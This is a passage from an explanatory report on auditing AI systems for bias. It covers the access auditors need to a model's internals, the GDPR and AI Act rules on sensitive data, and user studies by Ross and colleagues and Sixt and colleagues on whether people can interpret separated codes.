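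To check the labels, an auditor needs outside-the-box access, including the instructions given to the labellers and a sample of their work to relabel. Casper and colleagues add that it matters who produced the data, because an unrepresentative group can pass its biases on to a system. Labels for ethnic origin raise a further problem because the GDPR restricts the use of such data. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the 2026 amendments allow providers and users of any AI system to process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amendments don't require anyone to look for bias, so a bank may still have no labels for an auditor to check.

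Someone other than the developer needs to test the separation. Casper and colleagues show why internal access matters with the example of a language model that may adapt its answers to the user's politics. With black-box access, an auditor can only report that a search found no such answers. The auditor would have much stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers if no classifier could tell from its internal codes whether the user was conservative or liberal. But one classifier's failure doesn't show that all others would fail, as Elazar and Goldberg's attacker classifiers demonstrated, and a developer has little reason to keep looking for a better one. The auditor should therefore train new classifiers on data that the developer didn't choose. Guide Labs' own figures for Steerling-8B need the same check.

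Developers who know an auditor's tests can also adjust a system's outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw, Casper and colleagues warn.

Deeper access could expose trade secrets or let someone steal the model. To reduce these risks, Casper and colleagues suggest an interface that lets auditors run their own analyses but not copy the weights. Auditors could also design their tests on a mock model and have them run on the real one, or work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as international inspectors do at nuclear sites. AI audits could also adopt financial auditing's existing rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a safe and flexible interface is still an open research problem, partly because an outsider could use some internal quantities to reconstruct the weights.

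To test for leaks, the auditor needs the codes for a sample of people and a label for each person, but not the weights. To test Mediation as well, the auditor must be able to change a code and see the new decision.

In January 2024, Casper and colleagues found no widely adopted standards for AI audits. The outside audits that developers of leading systems had voluntarily allowed were mostly black-box. Article 77 of the amended AI Act gives more access to public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination. They can obtain information and documentation through the authority that supervises AI systems. These documents could show how the bank chose its labels, but they wouldn't be enough to train a new attacker.

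### Whether people can read a separated code

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested whether people understand the parts of a code. Participants used sliders, each controlling one number in a picture's code, to make that picture match a second one. Someone who didn't know that a slider controlled size had to experiment instead of setting it directly. Participants could skip a pair after 30 or 45 seconds.

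The main tests used paid online workers. Thirty worked with simple shapes or curves, and each tried three models: an ordinary autoencoder, a variational autoencoder and an ideal code with one number for each true factor. Another 105 worked with handwritten digits, and each used only one model. The digit models included InfoGAN, which learns to separate factors without labels, and a variational autoencoder with a penalty on dependence between the numbers in its code. A version of that autoencoder also learned from digit labels and had a separate control for the digit. The table gives the share of pairs that participants matched using codes with five sliders.

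| Model | Shapes (%) | Curves (%) | Digits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 15 | 34 | 38 |
| Variational autoencoder | 51 | 63 | 40 |
| InfoGAN | – | – | 51 |
| Penalty on dependence | – | – | 62 |
| Penalty and digit labels | – | – | 73 |
| Ideal code | 75 | 83 | – |

People clearly found separated codes easier to use, and the labelled model did best on digits. Its lead over the ordinary autoencoder in matches missed the very strict significance threshold that Ross and colleagues set for their 435 statistical tests, but the difference in how far the pictures were from the target during the attempts met it. The study may also understate the difference on digits because it excluded people who matched no pairs. In a version with ten sliders, it kept 88% of participants who used the labelled model but only 42% of those who used the ordinary autoencoder.

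Ten students also thought aloud while they worked on the digits. Those with five sliders gave the labelled control names such as "number" and "digit", which all meant the same thing. They agreed about several of the unlabelled sliders too, but their names for one included "curve", "TB Skew" and "up down bias". Even a well-separated part may therefore mean different things to different auditors if it has no label.

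With ten sliders instead of five, workers matched almost as many pairs using the labelled model (71%), but students' average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.6 to 2.4 out of 5. Ross and colleagues doubt that anyone can understand a code of 100 numbers unless only a few of them matter at a time.

A simpler task gave a misleading result. Another group of workers looked at examples and guessed whether one hidden number was low, medium or high. With curves, they were right 81% of the time for the ordinary autoencoder and 65% for the ideal code. The students who tried this task said they had just matched pictures by eye. An auditor may therefore read a value correctly without understanding what it stands for.

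The slider task measures whether people can control a decoder, but an auditor has to find out what a classifier relies on. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, tested this with 240 participants. A network sorted pictures of two invented animals, which differed in the position of their legs. The training pictures also linked each animal with certain colours and block shapes, and the network had learned to use both. Participants had to decide which attributes mattered to the network, using one of three aids:

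- a grid of 50 pictures sorted by the network's output
- series of pictures that changed gradually as the network's output changed
- concepts that a program had found inside the network, each illustrated with example pictures

The plain grid worked better than the concepts. The gradually changing pictures worked about as well as the grid overall, but helped people judge some attributes more accurately.

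This result weakens the assumption that showing people concepts will help them find a bias. It doesn't contradict Ross and colleagues, who compared separated codes with mixed ones and never with a grid of inputs and outputs. The concepts in this test had no labels and correlated only weakly with the network's output, so a well-separated code with named parts might do better. The grid also had an advantage that it would lack in a bank audit, because people can see an animal's colour at a glance but can't take in a year of transactions as quickly.

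Sixt and colleagues also asked participants in their pilot studies whether the network was fit for use. People said yes even when they knew it was biased, so auditors need to decide in advance which findings count as a failure.
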